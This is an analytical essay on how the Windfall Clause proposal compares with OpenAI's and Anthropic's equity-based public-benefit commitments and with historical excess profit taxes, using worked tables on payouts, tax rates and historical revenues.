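In 2023, The Economist reported that OpenAI had changed the cap to rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times would become 619 times after ten years and more than 3,800 times after twenty.

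In May 2025, OpenAI announced that it would drop the cap. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that the cap had made sense "when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but no longer did with many strong competitors, as quoted in TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*. This is a slightly odd reason to remove a cap, because if competition makes enormous profits unlikely, investors lose little by promising to hand over the excess. Altman's argument works better for the later investors, whose lower limits could have cost them money even if OpenAI was only moderately successful. He also wanted a simpler structure in which everyone owned ordinary shares.

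### The foundation's stake

The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of the company when the deal closed, a stake worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The foundation's percentage falls if OpenAI sells new shares and the foundation doesn't buy any.

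The foundation also received a warrant, which is a right to buy shares later at a set price. The warrant pays off if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the foundation gets more shares the higher the price is above that level. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion at the time, so it would have to be worth more than $5 trillion in 2040, assuming it issued no new shares. The foundation might get nothing from the warrant if a windfall came in 2030 and had faded by 2040.

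OpenAI hasn't published the number of shares the warrant covers, but a tax filing gives some idea of its value. At the end of 2025, the foundation had $140.2 billion of equity and rights (probably the warrant) to another $26.8 billion of shares, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

### What the non-profit gave up

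Whether the non-profit got a good deal depends on how much money OpenAI eventually makes. The *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the restructuring, puts the non-profit's earlier stake at about 2% of the equity plus all profits above the caps. That stake was therefore worth little unless OpenAI did extraordinarily well, in which case it was worth a very large amount.

Suppose the caps for all investors and employees total $1 trillion, an invented figure. In the modest case below, OpenAI pays out $50 billion a year after tax for ten years. In the windfall case, it earns 2% of GWP, or $2.56 trillion, in each of those years and pays out the $2.02 trillion left after 21% corporate tax. The table leaves out the warrant.

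| Arrangement | Ten-year total, modest success | Ten-year total, windfall |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 cap | $10 billion | $19.2 trillion |
| 26% stake | $130 billion | $5.3 trillion |
| Windfall Clause | nothing | $2.7 trillion |

The non-profit would have done better under the old cap once total payouts passed about $1.35 trillion, which is eight months of profit in the windfall case. Even if the caps had grown by 20% a year for a decade before the windfall, to $6.2 trillion, the non-profit would still have received about $14 trillion.

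The best-known attack on the deal came from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, he argued that the non-profit had previously held "the bulk of the profit interests" in a company worth well over $500 billion. He complained that outsiders could not judge the warrant without knowing its size. Unless the warrant is enormous, he is right that the non-profit gave up far more of any windfall than it kept.

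Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, defended the deal in *Built to benefit everyone*, writing that the non-profit now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Its shares also gain value whenever the company does. This is better than the cap, under which it might have waited decades and received nothing. The non-profit also did better than critics had feared during the negotiations, when a rumoured plan would have given it $30 billion and no profits above the caps.

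The attorneys general of California and Delaware spent nearly a year in talks with OpenAI before the deal closed. Their agreements gave the non-profit a veto over new model releases, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. The non-profit can also replace the company's directors at any time, so it has much more control than the 2020 proposal would give a distributor.

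The foundation's control over the company is limited because the two have nearly the same directors. When the deal closed, everyone on the foundation's board except Zico Kolter also sat on the company's board, and OpenAI said that one more director would leave the company's board within a year. If the foundation had to bargain with the company over the warrant or a new share issue, most of its directors would be on both sides.

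The foundation has spent little compared with what it owns. It began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations that year. According to a Chinese news report, 钛媒体's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, it approved $1 billion of grants in the eight months to early December 2026 and has paid out several hundred million dollars. Its initial commitment is $25 billion for curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI, with no stated deadline. At $1 billion every eight months, meeting that commitment would take almost 17 years. The foundation is still hiring, so it will probably speed up.

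### Altman's proposal for a public fund

In July 2026, news outlets reported that Altman had proposed a wider scheme in which the leading AI companies would each give 5% of their equity to a US public fund. Anthropic's share would be worth $75 billion at its $1.5 trillion valuation.

Asking every leading company for the same share means that none would lose investors to a less generous rival. In 2021, Bova and colleagues similarly proposed that the Clause take effect only once every competitor had signed. But Altman's proposal commits nobody until the companies and the government agree on it. A US fund would also presumably spend most of its money on Americans.

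In a windfall, the fund would get less from a 5% stake than a distributor would get under the Windfall Clause. If a company earned 2% of gross world product, the stake would entitle the fund to about $101 billion a year after tax, while the Clause would bring in $268 billion. If OpenAI issued new shares to contribute its 5%, its foundation's stake would also fall from 26% to 24.7%.

### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

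Anthropic announced its fund on 18 October 2026, a month before it went public. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the fund would start with 5% of the company's shares if stockholders approved. The board could add 2% "for every 50% increase in the company's value above a set baseline".

Anthropic's first contribution has gone ahead. *米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出 株価が5割上がるごとに最大2％追加* (2026), a 日本時事新聞 report on the company's final prospectus of 19 November, gives the amount as 846,840,960 shares. These were worth about $70 billion at the offer price of $83. Since the contribution went ahead, stockholders presumably approved it, though the report doesn't mention a vote.

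On 30 June, the fund's shares made up 5% of Anthropic's existing and potential shares, including those that lenders could claim by converting their loans. Anthropic then sold about 1.4 billion new shares in November, which diluted the fund's stake to roughly 4.5%.

The announcement did not make clear how the later contributions would work. If each step were half the baseline share price, the fund would gain 2% each time the price rose by another $41.50. A tenfold rise to $830 would pass 18 steps, and the fund could own 41% of the company. Under the prospectus, the fund's stake grows more slowly because each step is 50% above the last.

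| Step | Share price | Fund's maximum stake |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $83.00 | 5% |
| 1 | $124.50 | 7% |
| 2 | $186.75 | 9% |
| 3 | $280.13 | 11% |
| 4 | $420.19 | 13% |
| 5 | $630.28 | 15% |
| 6 | $945.42 | 17% |

A tenfold rise passes only five of these steps, so the maximum is 15%. The real figure would be slightly lower, because every issue of new shares, including those contributed to the fund, dilutes what the fund already owns.

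To pass a step, the shares must close above its price on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days, and their average closing price over the last ten days must also be above it, so a brief jump doesn't count. The board then decides whether to contribute anything, and it can give at most 2%. Anthropic compares the scheme to executive pay at technology companies, where executives often receive more shares as the company's value rises. Unlike the fund, a chief executive who reaches a share-price target usually has a contractual right to the award.

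### Who controls Anthropic's fund

Anthropic owns the fund outright, so it has not yet given the money away. Because the fund holds Anthropic shares, Anthropic in effect owns a piece of itself. The other shareholders lose nothing until the fund gives the shares away, or sells them and spends the proceeds. Unless the fund's rules prevent it, a later board could probably take the shares back.

Anthropic chose a limited liability company over a tax-exempt charity for the fund so that it could switch between kinds of giving. It mentions large donations to non-profits and direct payments to particular groups, such as workers whose lives AI disrupts. It had already committed $200 million to studying and addressing that disruption. The fund may sell its shares or give them away, but may not use them for lobbying or political donations in any country.

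In October, Anthropic had not said who would oversee the fund or receive its money, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). The prospectus provides some of these details. Anthropic's board will decide on payments until it approves separate rules for the fund. Four managers will then take over: chief executive Dario Amodei, president Daniela Amodei, their co-founder Jack Clark, and Neil Buddy Shah. Shah runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, which works on health care in poorer countries, and chairs the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's board.

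Larks warned in 2023 that a chief executive who controls a windfall fund has more reason to win the AI race. Anthropic's arrangement is uncomfortably close to that, because Dario Amodei will be one of four people in charge of a $70 billion fund that grows if the company succeeds. The ban on political spending rules out one of the main uses that worried Larks. Naming the beneficiaries in advance would remove more of the problem, but Anthropic hasn't done so.

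The Trust might be able to restrain the managers because it elects four of the board's seven directors, according to Zinner (2026) in *Anthropic After the IPO*. But Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees side with them. The chair of the Trust would also help run the fund that the Trust's directors were supposed to watch.

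### The founders' and employees' pledges

Anthropic says that about 20% of its shares will go to public benefit. The fund's 5% is a quarter of that. The rest comes from founders and employees, and from the company matching what employees give.

When Anthropic's co-founders started the company, each pledged to give away 80% of their shares. The prospectus describes these pledges as voluntary and revocable, and leaves the timing, amounts and recipients to each founder. In 2015, Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan similarly pledged to give away 99% of their Facebook shares during their lives, through a limited liability company. Such gifts can do a great deal of good, but the pledges are not legally enforceable.

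When Anthropic employees pledge shares to charity, the company matches them with non-voting shares. About half of its staff take part. The scheme cost Anthropic $2.1 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about 6% of its operating expenses. The company issued 30.6 million matching shares between January and March and another 28 million after September, worth about $4.9 billion in total at the offer price.

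Anthropic warned investors that decisions made for the public benefit could reduce its earnings per share, and that charities selling donated shares could push down the share price. These warnings are evidence that the promises cost shareholders something. They also protect the company legally, since buyers at the offering knew about the fund.

### Other companies

Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the leading Chinese developers appear to have made no comparable promise about their profits from AI. The closest is Google's 2004 plan to give its foundation about 1% of its equity and profits.

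Some companies have promised fixed sums instead. In July 2025, Microsoft said it would give schools and non-profits more than $4 billion in cash and technology over five years. That is about $800 million a year, or less than 0.7% of its pre-tax profit, and the amount wouldn't rise if AI made Microsoft far richer. In 2021, Tencent and Alibaba each pledged 100 billion yuan, about $15 billion, to social programmes while the Chinese government was pressing rich companies to share their wealth. Those pledges were unrelated to AI profits, but they suggest that political pressure can produce large promises quickly.

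Google owns 13.4% of Anthropic and Amazon owns 14.6%, so both will help pay for Anthropic's fund. If the fund gives away its first $70 billion of shares, Google will bear roughly $9 billion of the cost. Google has promised nothing about the profits from its own Gemini models.

### How the promises compare with the Clause

The next table puts the main promises beside the 2020 proposal.

| Promise | Trigger | What it gives | Recipient | Who can change it |
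|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cap, 2019–2025 | Investors reach their limits | All further profit | OpenAI's non-profit | OpenAI and the non-profit, which ended it |
| OpenAI Foundation's stake | None | 26% of shares in 2025 | The foundation | The foundation, though new share issues dilute it |
| OpenAI's warrant | Share price more than ten times higher after 15 years | Undisclosed number of shares | The foundation | OpenAI and the foundation |
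| Anthropic's first contribution | None | 5% of shares | A fund that Anthropic owns | The board, then four managers |
| Anthropic's later contributions | Each further 50% rise in share price | Up to 2% of shares | The same fund | The board, each time |
| Anthropic founders' pledges | None | 80% of each founder's shares | Causes each founder chooses | Each founder |
| Windfall Clause | Yearly profit above 0.1% of GWP | 1% to 50% of profit in each bracket | An outside distributor | Both parties, perhaps with outside approval |

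OpenAI's foundation has the firmest claim of any recipient so far, because it already owns its shares. A signatory could refuse to pay a distributor and fight it in court for years, but OpenAI can't simply stop the foundation from being a shareholder. Anthropic's promise of later contributions is the weakest of the companies' promises, because no outsider appears able to sue for them and the board could contribute nothing at every step without breaking it.

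The end of OpenAI's profit cap is a bad sign for the Clause. The cap was the only promise by a leading AI company that would have captured most of an extreme profit, and it lasted six and a half years. The intended recipient of the excess profit agreed to give up the cap long before there was any excess to collect, just as companies' prospects were improving. A Windfall Clause could end the same way if the signatory and the distributor were free to renegotiate it. Requiring outside approval might not prevent that, since two attorneys general reviewed OpenAI's deal and allowed it.

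The shares compare surprisingly well with the Clause payment in size. The next table shows the Clause payment for one year beside each shareholder's part of that year's profit after 21% corporate tax. It assumes that neither company issues other new shares, and it leaves out OpenAI's warrant. It values Anthropic at ten times its after-tax profit, which corresponds to a 10% discount rate, to work out which of Anthropic's steps the share price would pass.

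| Company's profit | Windfall Clause | OpenAI Foundation, 26% | Anthropic's fund, 5% | Anthropic's fund, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of GWP | $12 billion | $263 billion | $51 billion | $131 billion (13%) |
| 2% of GWP | $268 billion | $526 billion | $101 billion | $344 billion (17%) |
| 10% of GWP | $2,316 billion | $2,629 billion | $506 billion | $2,528 billion (25%) |

OpenAI's foundation would have a claim to more money than the Clause would raise until the company's profit reached about 11% of GWP. Anthropic's fund would also have a claim to more than the Clause would raise in every row if the board always gave the maximum, but to much less at 2% and 10% of GWP if the board stopped at 5%. The Clause pays cash every year, but a shareholder has to wait for dividends or sell shares. Mowshowitz expects no dividends from Anthropic, so its fund would have to sell shares, which would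 reduce its claim on later profits.

The shares are also available sooner than money from the Clause, which a distributor would not receive until the company earned 0.1% of GWP. OpenAI's foundation is making grants now, and Anthropic's fund could sell shares next year to help people who have just lost their jobs. Shares therefore address the complaint that the Clause does nothing until wealth is already extremely concentrated.

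Shares in one company are a risky way to prepare for a windfall that any of several companies might earn. If Google or a Chinese developer comes to dominate the market, OpenAI's and Anthropic's shares could lose most of their value just as many people need help, and the dominant company would owe nothing. If every leading company had signed a Windfall Clause, whichever of them earned the windfall would owe part of it.

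## How a compulsory windfall tax compares

A windfall tax, which economists often call an excess profits tax, takes part of a company's profit above a level that the law treats as normal. It applies to every company the law describes, including those that never promised to share their profits.

Windfall taxes usually target profits that come from luck. The Congressional Research Service's *Crude Oil Windfall Profits Taxes* (2022) describes the aim as taxing profit from an external event, such as a jump in oil prices. Profits from AI would be different, because the company would have spent years and a great deal of money trying to earn them. A tax on unexpected profits can't discourage investments already made, but investors who expect a tax may invest less.

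### What counts as normal profit

To measure excess profit, lawmakers have mostly compared a company's profit with either its past average or a fixed return on its capital. Suppose a company has $100 million of capital, earned $5 million a year before a war and now earns $30 million. Compared with its past profit, the excess is $25 million. If the law instead allows an 8% return on capital, the excess is $22 million. Hebous, Prihardini and Vernon (2022) note in *Excess Profit Taxes*, a study for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), that the United States made companies pay the larger of two such taxes in 1918 but let them choose the cheaper method in 1940.

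Neither standard suits an AI company well. A start-up that has been losing money has no normal profit to compare with, so a tax based on past averages would treat everything it earns as excess. The Tax Foundation, an American think tank that has long opposed these taxes, complained that they punish small and growing companies. A return on capital is fairer to newcomers, but it requires valuing the capital, and an AI model is much harder to value than a shipyard. If the law exempts a 10% return and taxes the excess at 30%, a company that adds $1 trillion to the stated value of its assets cuts its tax bill by $30 billion a year.

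Economists like the return-on-capital version because, in principle, it doesn't discourage investment. Suppose investors need 10% a year. An ordinary 21% tax on the whole return means that a project has to earn 12.7% before tax to give them that. A tax that exempts the first 10% leaves the hurdle at 10%, however high the rate on the rest. The Windfall Clause has no such exemption. A company in its 20% bracket needs 12.5% from a new project, or 16.9% if it also pays the ordinary tax and can't deduct its Clause payments. (These figures overstate the effect of US tax, because companies can now deduct most equipment and research costs immediately.)

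Risk complicates a windfall tax. Suppose twenty AI companies each invest $100 billion and only one succeeds. For the group to earn a normal return of 10%, the winner has to bring in $2.2 trillion. A 30% tax on everything above $110 billion, the winner's own investment plus a normal return, takes $627 billion and leaves the group with less than it invested. Hebous and colleagues point out that a government can avoid this by refunding the tax value of losses. Here it would owe each of the nineteen losers $33 billion, or $627 billion in total, so the tax would raise nothing, as it should when investors as a group earn only a normal return. Politicians would probably struggle to defend those refunds, though, and the Clause doesn't offer any either.

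### What past taxes raised

Twenty-two countries adopted some form of excess profits tax early in the First World War. Denmark's was known as the stew tax, after exporters who sold food to Germany. By 1918, Britain was taking 80% of profits above the pre-war standard, and the tax provided 32% of government revenue. Even so, according to the IMF study, British firms' average return on equity after tax rose from 9.8% before the war to 14.8% during it.

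The United States started in March 1917 with a rate of 8% on profits above 8% of capital, and by October the rates ran from 20% to 60%. For 1918, companies faced rates of 30% and 65% under one method and 80% under the other. A Federal Reserve memo, *Tapering off of Excess Profits Taxation after World War I* (1945), lists what companies owed for each year:

| Tax year | Excess and war profits taxes | Ordinary corporate income tax |
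|---|---|---|
| 1917 | $1.64 billion | $0.50 billion |
| 1918 | $2.51 billion | $0.65 billion |
| 1919 | $1.43 billion | $0.74 billion |
| 1920 | $0.99 billion | $0.64 billion |
| 1921 | $0.34 billion | $0.37 billion |

The total for the five years is $6.9 billion. Leibowitz and Zaritsky (1974), in *Excess Profits Taxation*, quote a former Treasury official who said these taxes brought in "the needed and expected funds". He calculated that wartime taxes took about 70% of the increase in profits. He also described long delays, extra assessments and refunds, partly because companies kept poor records and the law was unclear. One early dispute was over whether goodwill counted as capital.

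The Second World War tax was heavier. Tax Notes (2022) recounts that President Roosevelt asked for a steeply graduated tax on 1 July 1940, and Congress passed one by 8 October. A company could count as normal profit either 95% of its 1936–39 average or a return on its capital, initially 8%. The top rate rose from 50% to 95%, though a ceiling limited a company's total income taxes to 80% of its income. Keith and Brown, in *The Impact and Burden of Wartime Corporation Taxes*, put the tax at almost $8 billion for 1942, two-thirds of all the tax companies owed. Profits still grew, and The New Republic's *Profits by the Billion* reported that by 1944 they were more than twice their 1939 level, even after tax.

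Very high tax rates encourage waste. The government promised to return a tenth of the tax after the war, so the Tax Foundation puts the net rate at 85.5%. At that rate, an extra dollar of advertising cost shareholders 14.5 cents. In the Clause's 20% bracket, it would cost them 80 cents before ordinary tax.

The relief rules were another weakness. Companies could ask for a higher allowance if the base years had been abnormal for them, and Leibowitz and Zaritsky report thousands of appeals against the tax authority's decisions. The Clause avoids disputes about base years by measuring profits against world output, which is probably its best technical advantage over a windfall tax.

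During the Korean War, President Truman asked Congress in a letter (Truman Library, 1950) for an excess profits tax that would raise $4 billion a year. The Senate Finance Committee's *Excess Profits Tax Act of 1950* (1950) forecast that the tax would raise $3.2 billion from about 70,000 companies at that year's profits, and $4 billion to $5 billion if profits grew as expected in 1951. The tax added 30 percentage points to the ordinary 47% rate on profits above a normal level. A company could set that level at 85% of its average profit in its best three years from 1946 to 1949.

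Dugan and Zubrow (1954) wrote in *The Influence of the Excess Profits Tax on Business Decisions to Invest* that the business community and many tax experts had condemned the excess profits tax as one of the worst possible taxes. Their opposition doesn't show that the tax reduced investment, and evidence from the wars is weak either way, because governments were buying much of what the companies made.

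### Oil and gas taxes

Energy taxes are a better test in peacetime. In 1980, the United States introduced a "windfall profit tax" on oil, which taxed revenue above a set price whether or not the producer made a profit. Forecasters expected it to raise about $393 billion by the end of the decade but, mainly because oil prices fell, it raised only about $80 billion before Congress repealed it in 1988. Because the tax applied only to domestic oil, producers couldn't pass it on to customers, who could buy imports instead. Hebous and colleagues cite evidence that the tax reduced supply.

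The European Union's solidarity contribution of 2022 was closer to the wartime model. Fossil-fuel companies owed at least 33% of the part of their profit that was more than 20% above their 2018–21 average. A company that had averaged €10 billion and then earned €20 billion would owe at least €2.64 billion. The European Commission expected it to raise about €25 billion. Governments could use national taxes with a similar purpose instead, so the terms varied from country to country. EU tax laws normally need every government's consent, but ministers adopted this one under emergency powers that require only a large majority. ExxonMobil went to court, arguing that the ministers had no right to use those powers.

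Britain's Energy Profits Levy, also from 2022, began as an extra 25% tax on all profit from producing oil and gas in the UK, with no allowance for normal profit. The government expected it to raise £5 billion in the first year, and the Centre for Progressive Policy's *Funding fair growth* reports that it did. Ministers increased the rate to 35% in 2023 and 38% in 2024, when they also extended the levy to 2030. A temporary tax on AI profits could be raised and extended in the same way.

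The levy shows how much a tax's details can affect investment. At first, a company could deduct £180 for every £100 it invested. Together with older reliefs, this saved it about £91 in tax, so it paid only £9 of the cost. Shell said in October 2022 that it had not yet paid any of the levy because it was investing so heavily. Harbour Energy, a large North Sea producer, reported a profit of about $2.5 billion before tax for 2022 but only $8 million after tax, largely because of a one-off accounting charge for the levy. It cut jobs and investment in Britain. Both reactions could be sensible, since a company gains from the deductions only if it has projects worth funding.

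Temporary taxes can also make a losing project profitable after tax. Suppose a company faces a combined rate of 51% this year and 21% next year, and spends $100 this year on a project that will bring in $80 next year. Before tax, it loses $20. If it can deduct the full cost this year, it saves $51 in tax, so the project costs it $49. It keeps $63 of the $80 after tax, for a gain of $14. Hebous and colleagues use the industry term "gold-plating" for this, and prefer a permanent tax partly for that reason.

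### Taxing the $5 trillion company

In the 2020 report's example, a company that earned $5 trillion would owe $488 billion under the Clause. The next table compares that payment with several taxes, assuming that the United States can tax all the profit and that the company has $10 trillion of capital. A normal return of 10% on that capital is $1 trillion, which leaves $4 trillion of excess profit.

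| Charge | Sum owed | Share of profit |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | $488 billion | 9.8% |
| Ordinary US corporate tax, 21% | $1,050 billion | 21% |
| Extra 10% tax on the excess | $400 billion | 8% |
| Extra 30% tax on the excess, as in the Korean War | $1,200 billion | 24% |
| Extra 80% tax on the excess, the British rate in 1918 | $3,200 billion | 64% |

The ordinary tax alone would raise more than twice as much as the Clause, without a new law. The Clause would raise roughly as much as a 10% windfall tax. If the company had only $1 trillion of capital, a 10% tax on its excess profit would raise $490 billion, almost exactly as much as the Clause.

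The gap is much wider at today's profits. Nvidia's pre-tax profit averaged about $6 billion a year in the three years before the AI boom and reached $141 billion in the year to January 2026. A tax like the Korean War one would take roughly $40 billion of that, while the Clause would take $235 million.

The coordinated tax that Hebous and colleagues model would likewise raise large sums, even if no single company became enormous. They estimate that an extra 10% tax on multinationals' excess profits worldwide, leaving out oil and mining, would raise about $400 billion a year, or 16% of the world's corporate tax revenue. The estimate uses 2020 profits and assumes that companies don't change their behaviour, so the real figure would presumably be lower.

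### Paying both

A signatory would still owe ordinary tax, so what matters to its shareholders is the joint rate on each additional dollar. If the company can't deduct its Clause payments, the two rates simply add up. If it can deduct them in full, it pays tax only on what is left, and the joint rate is:

Clause rate + tax rate × (1 − Clause rate)

In the 20% bracket this comes to 0.20 + 0.21 × 0.80, or 36.8%.

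| Profit (% of GWP) | Clause rate | Joint rate, no deduction | Joint rate, full deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 1 | 1% | 22% | 21.8% |
| 1 to 10 | 20% | 41% | 36.8% |
| Above 10 | 50% | 71% | 60.5% |

Under the current US limits on deducting gifts, a company that gives away more than 10% of its income can deduct only 9 cents more in gifts for each further dollar it earns. In the clause's 20% bracket, corporate tax and the clause payment together come to 39.1% of that dollar, which is between the rates in the table's two columns.

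Deductions also shift part of the bill to the government. The $5 trillion company could deduct $438 billion of its $488 billion payment and save $92 billion in tax. Congress would surely notice that the Treasury was bearing nearly a fifth of the cost of a gift that might go mostly to foreigners.

If a government added a 30% windfall tax on excess profit to the existing corporate income tax and allowed no deductions, a company in the Clause's top bracket would owe 101% of each additional dollar and would be better off earning less. If the company could deduct its Clause payments from its taxable profit under both taxes, the rate would be 75.5%. A signatory therefore needs some protection against having to pay both the Clause and the taxes in full.

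### The case for each

The tax's biggest advantage is that it is compulsory, so it reaches companies that refuse to sign the Clause and those, like Nvidia, that perhaps nobody would have thought to ask. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that companies might also comply better with a tax, since a state has far more power to collect than a charity does.

A tax is also easier to justify democratically, because voters can hold a government to account for how it spends the money. O'Keefe and colleagues agree that democratic measures are often more legitimate, and they don't offer the Clause as a substitute for tax.

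The first argument for the Clause is political. Its proponents didn't expect governments to agree on taxing AI profits and sharing the money worldwide, whereas a Clause needs only the consent of a few companies. O'Keefe and colleagues made the same point in 2019, calling the Clause "more presently actionable" than dramatic tax reform. Companies might also prefer to donate, because people admire a gift more than a tax payment.

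This argument is persuasive about a worldwide tax but much less so about a national one. Roosevelt got his tax in just over three months, and in December 1950 the Senate committee backed one that applied retroactively from July. If an AI company made trillions while millions of people lost their jobs, Congress might well act as quickly. But wartime governments were taxing tens of thousands of companies, none of them nearly as rich as a company with 2% of the world's output would be. Those companies also needed government contracts and couldn't easily move their factories abroad.

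The main reason to seek an early commitment is that a company with a windfall could spend heavily to defeat a new tax. But it could use the same money to escape the Clause, as O'Keefe and colleagues admit. That might be easier, since a charity is a weaker opponent than a tax authority, and breaking a contract takes only one sympathetic court, while changing a tax law takes a majority in Congress. Congress could instead enact a tax now that applies only to profits above 1% of GWP. This would cost companies nothing at present, and the tax would be in place before any windfall and might be harder to escape than the Clause. A later Congress could repeal it, however, while a signatory can't cancel a contract on its own.

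The Clause is clearly better for people in other countries. The United States has typically spent about 1% of its federal budget on foreign aid. If it spent the same share of the $1.05 trillion from the $5 trillion company on aid, about $10 billion would go abroad, compared with up to $488 billion under the Clause.

Most other governments would struggle to tax the profit themselves. Hebous and colleagues looked at where multinationals outside the United States report excess profit. It came to about 1.9% of GDP in the median investment hub, usually a place with low taxes, and 0.01% in the median low-income country. A poor country that taxed excess profit on its own would collect almost nothing. Governments that instead tax American technology companies' local revenue risk retaliation. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025, two days after President Trump broke off trade talks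 over it.

### The global minimum tax

Hebous argues in *Has the Time Come for Excess Profit Taxes?* that coordination among countries could solve part of this problem. The closest existing example is the global minimum tax, which 137 countries agreed on in 2021. It applies to multinationals with yearly revenue of at least €750 million and sets a minimum tax rate of 15% on their profit in each country. If a company earns $10 billion in a country that taxes it at 5%, another government can collect the remaining 10%, or $1 billion. The actual sum would be somewhat lower because the rules exempt a modest return on local staff and equipment.

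The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea and others have put the tax into force. The United States has not, and the Trump administration threatened to retaliate against countries that used it to tax American companies. In January 2026, the countries involved agreed to a compromise exempting groups with American parents from the two rules that let one country top up tax on profit earned in another. The stated reason is that the United States has minimum taxes of its own. A country can still top up the tax on profit that American companies earn there.

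So the minimum tax now applies least to the companies most likely to earn a windfall. It was never a windfall tax anyway, because a company that pays 21% on all its profit in the United States is already above the minimum rate and would owe no minimum tax even if it earned $5 trillion. But a minimum tax can make other taxes more practical, because companies have less to gain by moving to a tax haven.

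The other half of the 2021 agreement looks more like a way to share AI profits between countries. It lets the countries where a very large company's customers live tax a quarter of the company's profit above 10% of revenue. If the $5 trillion company had a profit margin of 20%, it would have $25 trillion in revenue. Its customers' countries could tax $625 billion of its profit and would collect $131 billion at a rate of 21%. Most of that would go to rich countries, because they buy the most. In the IMF study, low-income countries do better if governments divide the profit among countries according to the number of employees or the value of assets in each, which would raise low-income countries' corporate tax revenue by 12% to 18%. This half of the agreement has not taken effect, and it probably won't without American support.

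### When a tax should replace the Clause

O'Keefe and colleagues want a legitimate global tax to replace the Clause, and would have an independent international body decide which taxes qualify.

If most of the world's governments agreed to tax AI windfalls and share the money by population, there would be little reason to collect the Clause payment too. If the company's home country raised its own tax and spent it at home, the rest of the world would still get no share. Real taxes would probably fall between these extremes. With the support of 137 countries, the 2021 tax agreement seems legitimate, but Kenya and Nigeria refused to join because they thought it gave developing countries too little. A body judging the agreement would approve it if it counted governments, but might not if it considered where the money went.

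The body's members would also face great pressure. In the $5 trillion example, a single decision could save the company $488 billion a year and cost the distributor its whole income. The company's home government would want its tax to qualify, since that would ease complaints about high rates at no cost to its budget.

A narrower rule might work better, with the contract reducing the payment only by the amount that a tax sends to people outside the taxing country. Suppose the United States raised $1.2 trillion from a windfall tax and gave 5% of it to a global fund. The company would then subtract $60 billion from its $488 billion payment. Accountants could mostly apply this rule without deciding whether a tax was legitimate, though they would have to stop governments from relabelling existing aid. The company would pay about $2.7 trillion in total, including ordinary tax, and would still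 keep $2.3 trillion.

### Whether promises delay taxes

A voluntary promise to share profits could weaken the case for requiring companies to share them. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss "moral licensing", in which people who have done something good feel freer to behave badly afterwards, and the related worry that the Clause would give companies political cover. They reply that many policies are worth pursuing despite this risk. In 2019 they hoped the Clause would instead prompt wider discussion of other solutions, including taxes.

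The Clause seems unusually well suited to delaying a tax, because politicians who wanted to avoid the subject could point to it for decades while it paid nothing. The promises companies have actually made carry less of this risk in one respect, because the shares already exist and people can ask where the money is. But those promises also come at a convenient time for the companies. Pollard and Grantham-Philips reported in October 2026 that AI companies were calling their plans to share wealth imperative just as they prepared to sell shares to the public.

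A signed Clause could also make a tax easier to pass. Legislators could draw on its definition of profit, its payment schedule and perhaps several years of accounts, and a company that had called 20% fair would find it hard to object to the same rate in a tax. The contract could forbid the signatory to use its payments as an argument against a tax. It could also let the company subtract a qualifying tax from what it owes under the Clause, which would give it less reason to oppose one.

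I think the danger that voluntary promises would delay a tax is real but modest. Governments have had since 2020 to tax AI windfalls. No company signed a Clause in those years, so something other than voluntary promises must have been holding governments back.

### What governments have proposed

Most current proposals would give the public shares in AI companies or set up a fund that companies pay into, and few resemble a windfall tax. Bernie Sanders's plan for a 50% public stake in the big American AI companies is the largest. If a company earned 2% of GWP, half of its profit after ordinary tax would be about $1 trillion a year, nearly four times the Clause payment. The stake would also pay if the company did only moderately well. But the Constitution requires the government to compensate owners when it takes their property, and the companies would certainly argue that this applies to taking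 half of their shares. A tax on future profit would be much safer legally.

Sanders has also called for a "robot tax" on large companies that replace workers with machines. In 2025, Senator Mark Kelly proposed that AI companies finance an AI Horizon Fund to pay for things such as retraining and infrastructure. Both plans would start while profits were still ordinary and would spend the money in the United States.

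On 6 July 2026, President Trump said that technology companies making "tremendous amounts of money" would be making "a contribution to the people of our country" (Chow, 2026, *Trump hints at public ‘contribution’ from US AI firms, sparking speculation*). He told his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, "You know what I'm talking about", but declined to say what form the contribution would take. News outlets reported Sam Altman's offer of shares the same month, and Anthropic announced its own fund in October.

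The remarks deserve some attention because this administration has taken stakes in companies before. In August 2025, it turned $8.9 billion of government support for the chipmaker Intel into about 10% of the company's shares, without a new tax law. The government could make a similar arrangement with AI companies much faster than it could introduce a tax, but the terms would depend on private bargaining with companies that need its permission for other things. In June 2026, for example, it used export controls to make Anthropic suspend its two most advanced models. A company in that position might find it hard to refuse a contribution, even one that was officially voluntary.

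Politicians abroad have also mostly favored public ownership. Liam Byrne's National AI Dividend Fund is a British example. In South Korea, Lee Jae-myung suggested in March 2025, three months before he became president, that if the country produced its own Nvidia, the public could own 30% of it and rely less on taxes. His government has since launched a fund of 150 trillion won (about $100 billion) to invest in AI, chips and other strategic industries, with about half the money meant to come from private investors. The fund could earn Koreans a share of future AI profits, but only from companies it chooses to back, and it could also lose money. A windfall tax would collect from whichever companies in the country succeeded, without the public having to invest first.
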